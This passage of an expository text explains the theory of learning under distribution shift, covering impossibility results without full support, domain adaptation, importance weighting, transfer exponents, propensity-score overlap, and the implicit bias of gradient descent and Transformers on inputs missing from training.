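Without full support, this guarantee can fail even if training can produce infinitely many inputs. Yang and colleagues prove that for any class of three or more yes-or-no rules on an infinite list of inputs, and any test distribution with full support, there is a training distribution with infinite support on which every learner can fail. For every learner and sample size, there is a rule in the class for which the learner's test error exceeds a fixed positive level with probability at least 1/2.

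Three yes-or-no answers can't all be different, so at least two of the three rules agree on every input. Each pair of rules has an *agreement set*, the inputs on which both give the same answer, and the three agreement sets together cover every input. Three finite sets can't cover an infinite list, so at least one pair agrees on infinitely many inputs.

In the table, "yes if even" and "yes if a multiple of 4" agree on all odd numbers and all multiples of 4, so the training data is identical under both rules if the training distribution produces all of these numbers and no others. The rules disagree on 2, 6, 10 and so on. If the test distribution halves the probability at each step as before, these numbers have a total test probability of 4/15, or about 0.27.

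Any answer the learner gives for 2 is wrong under one of the two rules, and the same goes for 6, 10 and the rest. Its test errors under the two rules therefore add up to at least 0.27, so one of them is at least 0.13. Because this is true for every possible sample, the probabilities of an error of at least 0.13 under the two rules add up to at least 1, so one of these probabilities is at least 1/2. For example, a learner that always prefers "yes if even" succeeds when that rule is true and always fails when the other rule is true.

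The theorem requires more than two rules. "Yes if even" and "yes if odd" give opposite answers on every input, so a single example tells them apart under any training distribution.

The theorem does not rule out every distribution without full support. A distribution that produces only the numbers 2 and 4 identifies all three rules in the table, because 2 separates the first from the other two and 4 separates the last from the other two. It succeeds with two inputs in its support, while the bad distribution fails with infinitely many. Training must be able to produce an input on which the remaining candidates disagree, and full support ensures this even when the candidates are not known in advance. The same preprint also studies training that covers inputs in a fixed order, such as from short to long, which raises further questions about extrapolation.

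### Why an unchanged labelling rule is not enough

It might seem that a learner could close the gap if it knew which inputs the test would contain. In *domain adaptation*, the learner gets labelled training examples and also unlabelled inputs from the test distribution. Ben-David and colleagues examine three assumptions that researchers have used to justify it:

- **Unchanged labelling:** the covariate-shift assumption that each input keeps its correct output.
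- **Similar inputs:** the two input distributions look alike to the hypothesis class. For every pair of predictors in the class, take the set of inputs on which they disagree, and compare its probability in training and in testing. The distance between the distributions is twice the largest difference.
- **A good joint predictor:** some predictor in the class has low error on both distributions.

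They ask which pairs of assumptions guarantee success for some learner:

| Assumptions | Enough to guarantee adaptation? |
|---|---|
| Unchanged labelling and similar inputs | No |
| Unchanged labelling and a good joint predictor | No |
| Similar inputs and a good joint predictor | Yes |

Ben-David and others showed in earlier work that, for any predictor in the class, training and test error differ by at most the distance between the training and test input distributions plus the smallest combined training and test error of any predictor in the class. If both quantities are small, a predictor with low training error also has low test error.

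Ben-David and colleagues show that unchanged labelling and similar input distributions are not enough for low training error to carry over. In their example, the training inputs are 0.001, 0.003, 0.005 and so on up to 0.999, all labelled 0, and the test inputs are 0, 0.002, 0.004 and so on up to 1. Any two threshold predictors disagree on an interval, and every interval has almost the same probability under both distributions. But the distributions share no inputs, so the test labels could all be 0 or all be 1 without breaking the assumption of unchanged labelling.

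The learner receives the same data in both cases. Its errors under the two labellings add up to 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. Unlabelled test inputs don't help, since they carry no information about which labelling is correct.

The other negative result uses the threshold example with the labels set to 0 between 0.97 and 0.99. Above 0.99, the training inputs have label 1, and they now alternate with the test inputs without coinciding. If the test labels are all 1, a predictor that always answers 1 makes no test errors and has a training error of 0.02. If the test labels are all 0, a predictor that switches from 1 to 0 at 0.97 makes no test errors and has a training error of 0.01. A good joint predictor exists in both cases, but the learner cannot determine which one it is.

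These examples use inputs with exactly zero training probability, but Ben-David and colleagues argue that giving each such input a very small weight would leave the phenomena unchanged. This is true if we fix the sample size first, because we can then make the weights so small that the sample almost certainly misses those inputs. But if we fix the training distribution first and let the sample grow, the missing labels eventually appear and the claim fails. The theorem on full support fixes the training distribution first, so it is compatible with the claim for a fixed sample size.

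Ben-David and colleagues also point out that the unchanged-labelling assumption does little to narrow down the test labels when the set of possible inputs is much larger than the samples. The same input will then rarely appear in both the training and test samples, so almost any labels are consistent with the assumption.

### Representations that hide the gap

A popular way to make the training and test distributions overlap is to change how the model represents its inputs. *Domain-invariant representation learning* trains a network to encode training and test inputs so that their encodings have similar distributions, while the encodings of training inputs still predict their labels. If the network discards whatever distinguishes the two distributions, the encodings can have the same support even when the inputs do not.

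A labelling rule can change for codes even when it stays the same for inputs. Suppose the apple machine encodes each apple by its colour alone. Both colours occur in training, so no code is missing. But all the green apples in training are small, and small green apples are sweet with chance 0.5. In another orchard, half the green apples are small and half are large, and the large ones are sweet with chance 0.7, so a green apple there is sweet with chance 0.6. Each kind of apple is as likely to be sweet as before, but the code "green" now covers a different mixture of sizes. Johansson and colleagues show that the rule for codes is guaranteed to stay the same for all pairs of distributions only if the encoding is invertible, meaning that one can recover the input from its code.

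The same paper also gives an example in which the test error is as large as possible. Inputs are points in a square, labelled 1 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. Training inputs come only from the upper-left and lower-right quarters, and test inputs only from the other two. A network could keep only the vertical position and predict 1 for the upper half, or keep only the horizontal position and predict 1 for the left half. Neither predictor makes any training errors, and in both cases the retained coordinate has the same distribution in training and testing. But on the test inputs, the predictor that uses vertical position is always right and the other is always wrong. The labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs don't show which predictor is better.

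Johansson and colleagues bound the test risk by the sum of three terms: the weighted training risk, a measure of how poorly the encoded training data cover the encoded test data, and the extra test error caused by information lost in the encoding. An engineer can estimate the first two from the available data, but the third depends on test labels. An invertible encoding makes the third term zero but cannot increase the overlap between training and test data. An encoding that discards information can shrink the second term, but it can also raise the third by an unknown amount.

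Requiring the distributions of codes to be equal can also be stricter than necessary. If testing uses only some of the kinds of input that occur in training, training already covers the test support and only the proportions differ. Johansson and colleagues compare two pairs of training and test distributions. In the first pair, training covers the whole test support, while in the second it misses a significant part. A standard distance measure is smaller for the second pair, although the first is the one where learning can succeed. Their own measure of missing support is 0 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. In their examples, training on the labelled source data alone often did better than enforcing invariance.

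### What stronger assumptions can rescue

All these impossibility results allow the labels outside the support to be anything in some large set. An assumption that shrinks this set can restore the guarantee. In the interleaved example, suppose we know that the correct label changes at most ten times between 0 and 1. The training labels are all 0, so a test input between two training inputs can have label 1 only if the label changes twice, once on each side of it. The two test inputs at the ends need only one change each. At most six of the 501 test inputs can have label 1, so a predictor that always answers 0 has a test error of at most 1.2%, even though no test input could have occurred in training.

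Johansson and colleagues use an assumption of this kind to tighten their bound. They assume that the loss belongs to a known family, such as functions that change smoothly, rather than assuming the worst possible loss wherever training data are sparse. Suppose the diagnostic model's expected loss is 0.01 at age 65 and can rise by at most 0.02 with each further year. It is then at most 0.21 for patients aged up to 75. If no patient is older than 75, the patients over 65 add at most 0.021 to the test risk, compared with 0.10 in the original bound. However, the limit on how fast the loss rises has to come from medical knowledge.

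Other assumptions concern how the data are generated. Lu and colleagues describe a method for cases where the same causal mechanism produces the training and test data, and only the distributions of its independent causes differ. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) defines a class of shifts in which some associations are causally stable and others are spurious, and describes when different invariant-learning methods succeed or fail under these shifts. Ben-David and colleagues ask for assumptions that a specialist in the subject could judge. This seems sensible because the training data cannot show whether the assumptions hold.

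Experiments suggest that real tasks often have some structure of this kind. In a common benchmark, a model is trained on plain images of handwritten digits and tested on digits laid over colour photographs. These test images lie outside the training support. Johansson and colleagues report that earlier studies reached more than 55% accuracy with the plain digits alone, compared with about 10% for random guessing. Adding unlabelled test images to the training data raised this to more than 80%, and training with labelled test images gave more than 95%.

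## Is any positive probability enough, however small?

Full support ensures that every discrete input eventually appears in the training data, but it sets no limit on how long that takes. The chance (1 − p)ⁿ of missing an input with probability p is at most e^(−pn), so a learner can bring it down to δ by taking

n = ln(1/δ)/p

draws. For p = 0.000001 and δ = 1%, that is about 4.6 million.

One appearance of an input is enough to learn its label only if the label has no randomness. If large green apples are sweet with probability 0.7, an engineer needs about 80 of them to estimate that probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. If one apple in a million is large and green, she has to collect about 80 million apples.

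### Sample sizes for telling rules apart

The guarantee for finitely many rules under full support has the same weakness, because the required sample size depends on a, the smallest probability that two rules disagree. Suppose there are 100 candidate rules and the labels have no noise. Each of the 99 wrong rules fits all n examples with probability at most e^(−an). The probability that at least one of them does is at most the sum of these bounds, 99e^(−an) (the union bound). Setting this equal to 0.01 gives n = ln(9,900)/a, or about 9.2/a.

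With 100 rules and a = 10⁻³, about 9,200 examples are enough to keep the chance of failure to 1%. If a is 10⁻⁹, about 9.2 billion are needed. The number of rules matters much less. Increasing it from 100 to a million only doubles the required sample.

No single sample size is enough to tell two rules apart under every training distribution with full support. For any sample size n, the distribution can give the inputs on which the rules disagree a total probability of only 1/(100n), and the sample then misses all of them about 99% of the time.

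### When the density ratio has no upper limit

For continuous inputs, the density ratio measures how thinly the training distribution covers the test inputs. Suppose a diagnostic model takes a blood-test score as input. Scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1), at the hospital that supplies the training data, and N(3,1) at the hospital that uses the model. Both distributions have full support on the real line, but a model that misdiagnoses everyone with a score above 3 has a training risk of 0.00135 and a test risk of at least 0.5.

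The density ratio is w(x) = e^(3x − 4.5), which grows without limit, so a bound that uses its largest value says nothing. Its mean square over the training distribution is finite:

E_P[w²] = E_P[e^(6x − 9)] = e^(18 − 9) = e⁹ ≈ 8,100.

The middle step uses the fact that e^(tx) has mean e^(t²/2) when x follows N(0,1). For a loss between 0 and 1, the importance-weighted estimate of the test risk from n training examples has variance at most E_P[w²]/n. With n examples from the test distribution, the bound is 1/n. A million weighted records from the first hospital therefore give about the same variance bound as 123 records from the second.

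*Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, 2010) proved learning guarantees for unbounded weights, provided this mean square is finite. But the mean square can overstate the difficulty, because rare, enormous weights dominate it. Here most of it comes from scores around 6, and only one training patient in a billion scores above 6.

*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) instead uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the test distribution from the training distribution, which is the average of log w over the test distribution. It shows that, in a fairly general setting, about e^KL samples are necessary and sufficient for accurate estimation. In the example, the divergence is 4.5, so accurate estimation takes about e^4.5, or 90, samples.

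This threshold is only accurate on a logarithmic scale. The bounds, which *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates in full, also depend on how much log w varies between test inputs. Its standard deviation here is 3, and a change of 3 in log w multiplies the weight by 20. A calculation of how far the training scores reach shows how gradual the improvement is:

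| Training patients | Highest training score (median) | Share of test patients below it |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 2.4 | 28% |
| 8,100 | 3.8 | 78% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.8 | 97% |

*Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that e^KL never exceeds the mean squared ratio, but that the gap between them has no limit. If scores at the second hospital have mean 0 and variance 2, the mean squared ratio is infinite, while e^KL is about 1.2. The weighted estimate can be accurate in most samples and still have infinite variance, because very rare samples can produce enormous errors.

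These figures measure the loss of accuracy from weighting, which can be much larger than the loss from the shift itself. Suppose the correct output is a linear function of the score plus noise of variance σ², and an analyst fits a line to n training patients without weights. Her average squared error on patients from N(3,1) is about 11σ²/n. If she fitted the line to n of those patients instead, it would be 2σ²/n. The shift therefore multiplies her error by 5.5, compared with a factor of thousands for weighting.

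Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022), in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*, study more flexible curves. If the density ratio is bounded, a method that penalises rough curves achieves the best possible rate up to a logarithmic factor, and it needs to know only the bound. Minimising the training error over the same set of curves without a penalty does worse. If the ratio is unbounded but has a finite mean square, they weight the training examples and cap the largest weights.

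### Zero probability inside the support

A test input can also have zero training probability without causing much trouble. Suppose a greenhouse controller reads two thermometers. In training, the readings vary independently and evenly over a square. In use, the thermometers hang side by side and always agree, so every test input lies on the square's diagonal. The diagonal has zero area and therefore zero training probability, so no density ratio exists. Training inputs still occur arbitrarily close to every point on the diagonal, so if the correct output changes smoothly, a model can learn it there from nearby examples. But if the rule is to sound an alarm only when the readings agree exactly, the training data never include an alarm.

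Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure this kind of closeness with the *transfer exponent*. Let B(x, r) be the ball of radius r around a test input x, with distances scaled so that the input space has diameter 1. The transfer exponent is the smallest γ for which some positive constant C satisfies

P(B(x, r)) ≥ C · Q(B(x, r)) · r^γ

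for all radii up to 1 and all test inputs, except perhaps a set of test probability zero. A small ball around a point on the diagonal has training probability proportional to r² and test probability proportional to r, so the greenhouse has γ = 1. Other cases give different values:

| Training and test distributions | Transfer exponent |
|---|---|
| The density ratio has an upper limit | 0 |
| The test inputs fill a line inside a three-dimensional training region | 2 |
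| The test density is even, but the training density falls to zero at one point as the square of the distance | 2 |
| The same, but the training density falls as e^(−1/distance) | Infinite |
| The test support extends beyond the training support | Infinite |

In the fourth row, the training support contains every test input, but training data are so scarce near one point that the exponent is infinite. The exponent is also infinite when part of the test support lies outside the training support.

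Kpotufe and Martinet use the exponent to find *minimax rates*, which describe how fast the best learner's error shrinks on the hardest problem in a class. Suppose the test inputs fill a line evenly, and the chance of each label changes at most in proportion to the distance between inputs. With no further assumption about noise, the excess error shrinks like n^(−1/(3 + γ)). Halving the excess error takes 8 times as much training data when γ is 0, 16 times as much when γ is 1, and 32 times as much when γ is 2. A nearest-neighbour classifier achieves this rate up to a constant, and no learner can achieve a faster rate, even if it knows both input distributions exactly.

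By the same result, leaving out constants, a million training examples are as useful as about 32,000 labelled examples from the test distribution when γ is 1, and about 4,000 when γ is 2. The exponent γ also depends on the direction of the shift. It is infinite for a controller that trains on matching thermometer readings and then receives independent ones, because most of the square lies outside the training support.

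Wang, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds*, allow test inputs that lie on or near a thin surface inside the training support. Their example is one person's handwritten digits within a large collection of images. The training density must be positive around the test point, and the correct output must be smooth there. Without any labelled test examples, the squared error at that point shrinks like

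n^(−2β/(2β + D)),

where D is the dimension of the training inputs and β measures smoothness, roughly as the number of derivatives. This is the usual rate for learning a smooth function in D dimensions, so the zero probability of the surface does not slow it down. With D = 10, halving the squared error takes 64 times as much data if β is 1, but only 4 times as much if β is 5.

Labelled test examples speed up learning because they are concentrated near the surface. Wang and colleagues find that the best rate is the same as if the test inputs lay exactly on the surface, as long as their distance from it stays below a threshold. Beyond that threshold, the labelled test examples help less as the distance grows.

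### Long tails

The transfer exponent is less useful when inputs have no upper limit. Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, points out that it then becomes infinite. He replaces it with the *transfer function*

T(γ) = E_Q[p(X)^(−γ)],

which averages a power of 1/p over the test inputs, where p is the training density. The function is large if many test inputs fall where training data are scarce. The *integrability index* γ* is the point beyond which it becomes infinite.

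For example, a model might predict the cost of a hospital visit from the length of the stay. Suppose stays follow an exponential distribution, with a mean of 4 days in training and a longer mean in use. The index is then the training mean divided by the test mean. If the cost changes at most in proportion to the length of stay, the squared error shrinks roughly like n^(−γ*), but never faster than n^(−2/3):

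- With a test mean of up to 6 days, the rate is n^(−2/3), the same as with no shift.
- With a mean of 8 days, it is n^(−1/2), so halving the squared error takes 4 times as much data.
- With a mean of 40 days, it is n^(−1/10), and halving the squared error takes about 1,000 times as much data.

All these distributions have the same support, so support alone could not tell them apart.

Combining data from both distributions can give a lower error than using either alone. Suppose there are a million training records with a mean stay of 4 days and 10,000 labelled test records with a mean stay of 8 days. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, Zamolodtchikov's rates give a squared error of 0.001 from the training records alone, 0.0022 from the test records alone, and 0.0005 from both together. The training records are more informative about short stays, and the test records about very long ones.

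Zamolodtchikov's theory requires the probability of a small ball to be roughly proportional to the density at its centre, which excludes normal distributions. *Nearest-neighbour matching on unbounded supports and covariate shift transfer* (Viel, 2026) covers normal distributions for the easier task of estimating an average over the test distribution, such as the test risk of a fixed model. Its simplest method gives each unlabelled test input the loss of its nearest training example and averages these losses. The main condition is again a finite mean squared density ratio. The test distribution's tail can be somewhat heavier than the training distribution's, but in many cases not twice as heavy.

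### Many small differences

Small shifts in many features can together produce a large density ratio. If 100 independent normal features each shift by 0.3 standard deviations, the mean squared ratio is (e^0.09)¹⁰⁰ = e⁹, the same as if one feature shifted by 3 standard deviations.

This problem arises in observational studies, where doctors decide which patients get a treatment. To estimate how treated patients would have done without it, an analyst has to learn from untreated patients. The untreated patients then supply the training distribution, and the treated patients supply the test distribution. The *propensity score* e(x) is the chance that a patient with characteristics x gets the treatment. *Overlap* requires e(x) to lie strictly between 0 and 1. *Strict overlap* requires e(x) to stay between η and 1 − η for some fixed η above zero, which keeps the density ratio between two positive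 constants.

Suppose doctors treat half of all patients and record 100 independent symptoms. Each symptom occurs in 60% of treated and 40% of untreated patients. Every combination of symptoms can occur in both groups, so both distributions have full support. A single symptom only moves the propensity score from 0.5 to 0.6. But for a patient with all 100 symptoms, the odds of treatment are 1.5¹⁰⁰ to 1, or about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1. Counting symptoms identifies a patient's group about 98% of the time, and only about 6% of patients have a propensity score between 0.1 and 0.9.

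D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, prove a general limit on how much the groups can differ under strict overlap. If doctors treat half the patients, and the p characteristics are independent with variance 1 in each group, then the average gap between the group means is at most

√(1/(η(1 − η)) − 4) / √p.

For η = 0.1, the limit is 0.84 with 10 characteristics, 0.27 with 100, and 0.027 with 10,000. The groups in the symptom example differ by 0.41 standard deviations on each of 100 symptoms, which exceeds the limit of 0.27. For normally distributed characteristics, strict overlap is impossible unless the two groups have identical distributions.

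The limit is much looser if the characteristics are highly correlated, since many of them then carry the same information. Strict overlap is also more plausible if the treatment decision depends on only a few characteristics. But analysts often add characteristics to avoid missing a reason why treated and untreated patients differ. Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that adding characteristics usually makes it more plausible that the analyst has accounted for every such reason, but less plausible that the groups overlap.

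A common remedy is to drop patients whose propensity scores are close to 0 or 1. In the symptom example, keeping only patients with scores between 0.1 and 0.9 would discard about 94% of them, and the estimate would apply only to the rest. But strict overlap is not always necessary. D'Amour and colleagues note that if the treatment has the same effect on everyone, overlap in part of the population is enough. Viel's conditions also allow the chance of treatment to approach zero.

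### Can data tell zero from tiny?

Seeing an input once shows that its probability is positive, barring recording errors, but its absence from a sample does not show that its probability is zero. Suppose two orchards differ only in that one never produces large green apples, while in the other they are one in a billion. An analyst tries to tell which orchard a sample of a million apples came from. A sample from the second orchard contains no large green apples 99.9% of the time, so for any test, the probability of mistaking the first orchard for the second plus the probability of the reverse mistake is at least 0.999.

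A sample can give an upper limit on an input's probability, though. If an input does not appear in n draws, its probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because an input with probability 3/n would be missing only 5% of the time. After a million draws, the limit is three in a million. This limit does not guarantee anything about the model's answer on that input, and people may still use the model mostly on such inputs.

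Müller and colleagues argue that it makes no apparent difference to a neural network whether an input has zero probability or a probability very close to zero, since either way the input is usually missing from the training data. They trained small transformers to read a set of points and predict further values. The points came from step functions, which jump from one level to another, with normally distributed noise added. This noise gives every possible set of output values a positive density, so even very unusual sets of points were in the training support. Müller and colleagues could also calculate the ideal predictions exactly.

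The network stayed close to the ideal predictions on likely sets of points. As Müller and colleagues moved the levels further apart and made the sets less likely, the network increasingly predicted from the nearest points. They expect its predictions to become correct throughout the support as training grows without limit, but their longest training runs covered at most about 26 million sets of points. The demonstration uses one small network and one family of functions, so it does not show how unlikely an input must be before other models fail.

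## What does a trained model do on inputs it could never have seen?

A trained model produces an output for every input, including inputs with zero training probability. Its outputs on those inputs don't affect the training loss, so they depend on the rest of the training procedure, such as the initial weights, the architecture and the learning rate. The *implicit bias* of a procedure is its tendency to reach one particular solution among many with equal training loss.

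### Gradient descent on a linear model

Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and repeatedly moves them a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If the model is linear and the loss is half the squared error, one step on an example (x, y) changes the weight of feature i as follows:

wᵢ ← wᵢ − η · (prediction − y) · xᵢ

Here η is the *learning rate*, which sets the step size. The change is proportional to xᵢ, so a weight whose input is always zero never changes.

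For example, a building's alarm model might take input from a smoke detector that stayed at 0 throughout training. If the detector's weight was randomly initialized to 0.3, it is still 0.3 after any number of training steps. When the detector first reads 1, this random weight adds 0.3 to the output.

Many engineers also use *weight decay*, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, a weight that gets no gradient is multiplied by (1 − ηλ) at each step. If η is 0.1 and λ is 0.01, the factor is 0.999, and the weight of 0.3 falls to 0.11 after 1,000 steps and to about 0.00001 after 10,000. The smoke detector then has almost no effect on the model's output, but the training data supports this no more than it supports adding 0.3.

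The two sensors that always agreed in training are a less obvious case. The true weights were (2, 1), but every pair that adds up to 3 had zero loss. Since the two inputs are always equal, each step changes both weights by the same amount. The gap between the weights therefore stays as it was at the start:

| Initial weights | Final weights | Prediction at (1, 0), where the truth is 2 |
|---|---|---|
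| (0, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) | 1.5 |
| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 2 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| (10, 0) | (6.5, −3.5) | 6.5 |

The second row is right by luck. Weight decay would multiply the gap by (1 − ηλ) at every step, so all four runs would end up close to (1.5, 1.5).

When gradient descent on a linear model starts from zero weights, it finds the shortest weight vector that fits the data (the minimum-norm solution). Each step adds a multiple of a training input to the weights, so the final weight vector w is a combination of training inputs. Any other solution has the form w + d, where d has zero dot product with every training input. This makes d perpendicular to w, so by Pythagoras's theorem w + d is longer than w. In the sensor example, the learned weights (1.5, 1.5) have squared length 4.5, while the true weights have squared length 5.

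The smallest-norm solution depends on how the engineer represents the inputs. If she records the first sensor in units ten times smaller, its readings become ten times larger. Gradient descent from zero still fits the training data perfectly, but when the second sensor fails, the model predicts 2.97 instead of 1.5.

### Missing combinations of bits

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies what more complicated models do when some combinations of inputs never occur in training. Each input is a list of bits, each +1 or −1. The model is trained on every input outside a missing region, fits them all without error, and is tested only on the missing region. Its test performance therefore depends only on the implicit bias.

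The analysis uses the *Fourier–Walsh expansion*, which writes any function of such bits as a weighted sum of products of bits. For three bits, the possible products are 1, x₁, x₂, x₃, x₁x₂, x₁x₃, x₂x₃ and x₁x₂x₃. The coefficient of each product is the average of the function times that product over all inputs.

Consider three voters who each vote +1 or −1. The majority agrees with voter 1 in six of the eight possible cases and disagrees in two, so the coefficient of x₁ is (6 − 2)/8 = 1/2. Working out the other coefficients in the same way gives

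Maj(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2.

The *degree* of a product is the number of bits in it. The *degree profile* of a function lists the sum of its squared coefficients at each degree, starting from the highest. The three-bit majority function has profile (1/4, 0, 3/4, 0), because its one product of degree 3 has coefficient −1/2 and its three products of degree 1 each have coefficient 1/2. The lower of two profiles is the one with the smaller entry at the first position where they differ.

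The *minimum-degree interpolator* is the function with the lowest degree profile among those that fit the training data. There is only one, because if two different functions tied, their average would also fit the data and have a lower profile.

### The three-voter example

Now suppose that voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in training. At least one of them always votes +1, so (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂) is zero on every training input. We can therefore add any multiple of it to the majority function without changing a single training prediction:

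Maj(x) + Δ(x)(1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)

The multiplier Δ can be any function of the votes. It has an effect only when voters 1 and 2 both vote −1, so we lose nothing by writing it as a + bx₃ for two numbers a and b. Multiplying out shows which choice has the lowest degree profile:

1. The coefficient of x₁x₂x₃ is b − 1/2, so b must be 1/2 to remove the term of degree 3.
2. The coefficients of degree 2 are then a for x₁x₂ and −1/2 for both x₁x₃ and x₂x₃. The sum of their squares is smallest when a is 0.

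The minimum-degree interpolator is therefore

(x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₃)/2.

| Votes of 1 and 2 | Vote of 3 | In training? | True majority | Minimum-degree interpolator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both +1 | Either | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| One of each | +1 | Yes | +1 | +1 |
| One of each | −1 | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| Both −1 | +1 | No | −1 | +1 |
| Both −1 | −1 | No | −1 | −3 |

When voters 1 and 2 both vote −1 and voter 3 votes +1, this function predicts the wrong winner. When all three vote −1, it outputs −3, which is not a possible majority value. Its degree profile is (0, 1/2, 3/2, 0), which counts as lower than the majority's because the first entry is 0 instead of 1/4, even though the function's squared coefficients add up to twice as much.

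Abbe and colleagues trained four kinds of network on this task, with 37 irrelevant bits added to the input and 32,768 training examples. A random features model, described below, learned the minimum-degree interpolator, and a Transformer came close to it. The other two learned a mixture of the interpolator and the majority function. None of the four recovered the majority function itself, although that function, unlike the minimum-degree interpolator, treats the three voters alike.

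### Why small weights can mean low degree

The link between gradient descent and low degree is clearest in the *random features model*. This network has one hidden layer, and training changes only the output weights, leaving the hidden weights at their random initial values. The output is linear in the trained weights, and gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest norm.

Each random feature has only small coefficients on high-degree products. With d input bits, the squared coefficient of a degree-k product averages roughly 1/dᵏ. The output weights must therefore be large to build such a product from these features, and giving a degree-k product the coefficient c adds roughly c²dᵏ to their squared norm.

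In the voting task with 40 bits, leaving out constants, the majority function has a squared norm of 3/4 · 40 + 1/4 · 64,000, or about 16,000. The minimum-degree interpolator has a squared norm of 3/2 · 40 + 1/2 · 1,600 = 860. As irrelevant bits are added, the highest-degree terms dominate the norm, so the solution with the smallest norm approaches the minimum-degree interpolator.

Abbe and colleagues proved that this bias exists for three kinds of model and only observed it in Transformers:

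| Model | Missing inputs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | Any pattern in a fixed number of bits | Proof, as the numbers of features and irrelevant bits grow |
| Diagonal linear networks with at least two layers | One bit always +1, linear rule | Proof for small initial weights |
| Fully connected linear networks with two layers | The same | Proof for small initial weights, with a condition on their relative sizes |
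| Deeper fully connected linear networks | The same | Conjecture, with a supporting experiment on four layers |
| Encoder-only Transformers | Several patterns | Experiments |

The proof for random features also restricts the activation function, the nonlinear function that each hidden unit applies. The common *ReLU* activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doesn't satisfy the restriction. With ReLU, the model is still biased toward degree 1 over degree 2, but not necessarily toward degree 3 over degree 4.

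The linear networks show how much the architecture matters. Suppose a warehouse's heat loss is 5 − 2x, where x is +1 when the door is shut and −1 when it is open, and all the training data come from days with the door shut. The correct output is then always 3. A model with a constant and a weight for the door can reach 3 in many ways:

- **One layer:** in ordinary linear regression started at zero, the constant and the door's weight get the same gradient, so both end at 1.5. With the door open, the model predicts a heat loss of 0.
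- **Several layers:** in a *diagonal linear network*, the door's coefficient is a product of several weights. If all of them start close to zero, their gradients are tiny, while the constant can grow immediately. By the time the constant has reached 3, there is almost no error left for the door's weights to correct. With the door open, the model still predicts about 3.

The correct value is 7, so both models are wrong. They also disagree with each other, even though they fit the same data and can represent the same set of functions. The second model has learned the minimum-degree interpolator, which leaves out the door.

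Abbe and colleagues trained a 12-layer Transformer on 15-bit inputs. In one task the correct output was x₁x₂, and the two bits were never both −1 in training. The minimum-degree interpolator is x₁ + x₂ − 1, which gives −3 when both bits are −1, although the correct output is +1. The Transformer learned a function very close to this interpolator. It also came close to the minimum-degree interpolator in two other tasks with different missing regions.

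The same bias can explain why a model that learns from short inputs fails on longer ones. One example is *parity*, the product of all the bits, with the number of −1s standing for the input's length. If training includes only inputs with at most r of them, exactly one function of degree r or less fits the data. For three bits and r = 1, this function is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2, which outputs −5 instead of −1 when all three bits are −1. For 15 bits and r = 6, its mean squared error over all inputs exceeds nine million, although every correct answer is +1 or −1. In the experiments, a network with four hidden layers partially followed this pattern, learning less of the true parity function when r was lower.

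### Where the bias weakens

The minimum-degree result for random features assumes that the rule is *sparse*, meaning it depends on only a few of the input bits. The bias towards minimum degree can disappear when the rule uses all of them. Abbe and colleagues trained a Transformer on the product of four bits, one of which was always +1. When the input contained only those four bits, the Transformer almost recovered the true product, including its dependence on the constant bit. As they added a few irrelevant bits, the learned function moved quickly towards the minimum-degree interpolator. They regard the four-bit result as a boundary case.

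For a network with four hidden layers, raising the learning rate also increased the share of the true function in the learned mixture, but this share stayed below one half at every learning rate at which training worked.

The type of attention also makes a difference. In the main experiments, every position in the Transformer could use information from every other position. Language models that generate text usually have *causal attention*, in which each position can use only itself and earlier positions. Abbe and colleagues tested this on the product of two bits out of 16, with one of the two fixed at +1 in training. Every function of the two bits that fits is a mixture: a share α of the true product, and a share 1 − α of the minimum-degree interpolator, which ignores the fixed bit. The average shares included these:

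| Bits in the product | Fixed bit | α without position information | α with position information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st and 2nd | 1st | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 1st and 2nd | 2nd | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3rd and 9th | 3rd | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 15th and 16th | 15th | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 15th and 16th | 16th | 0.47 | 0.01 |

If the fixed bit flips to −1, the model outputs (1 − 2α) times the other bit, while the correct output is −1 times that bit. With α = 0.55 the output is close to zero, so a share near one half doesn't mean that the model is right half the time. The position of the fixed bit had a large effect even though the task was the same in every row.

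Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, show that the bias can fail when inputs have more than two values. They trained a Transformer to multiply two numbers, each −1, 0 or 1, among 15 inputs. At least one of the two numbers was always 1 in training. The minimum-degree interpolator is again x₁ + x₂ − 1, but the Transformer instead converged to something very close to

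(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²)/2.

This polynomial has degree 4, but on these inputs it is simply the smaller of the two numbers. It fits the training data because if one number is 1, the product and the minimum both equal the other number:

| Inputs missing from training | True product | Minimum-degree interpolator | Polynomial near the Transformer's solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
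| −1 and 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 and −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |

So a Transformer may be biased toward simple rules without being biased toward low-degree polynomials. The comparison with the earlier experiments is inexact, though, because Pushkin and colleagues trained for longer and used a higher learning rate. When they repeated the run with the earlier learning rate, the coefficients had not settled after six million steps, but the product x₁x₂ seemed likely to dominate.

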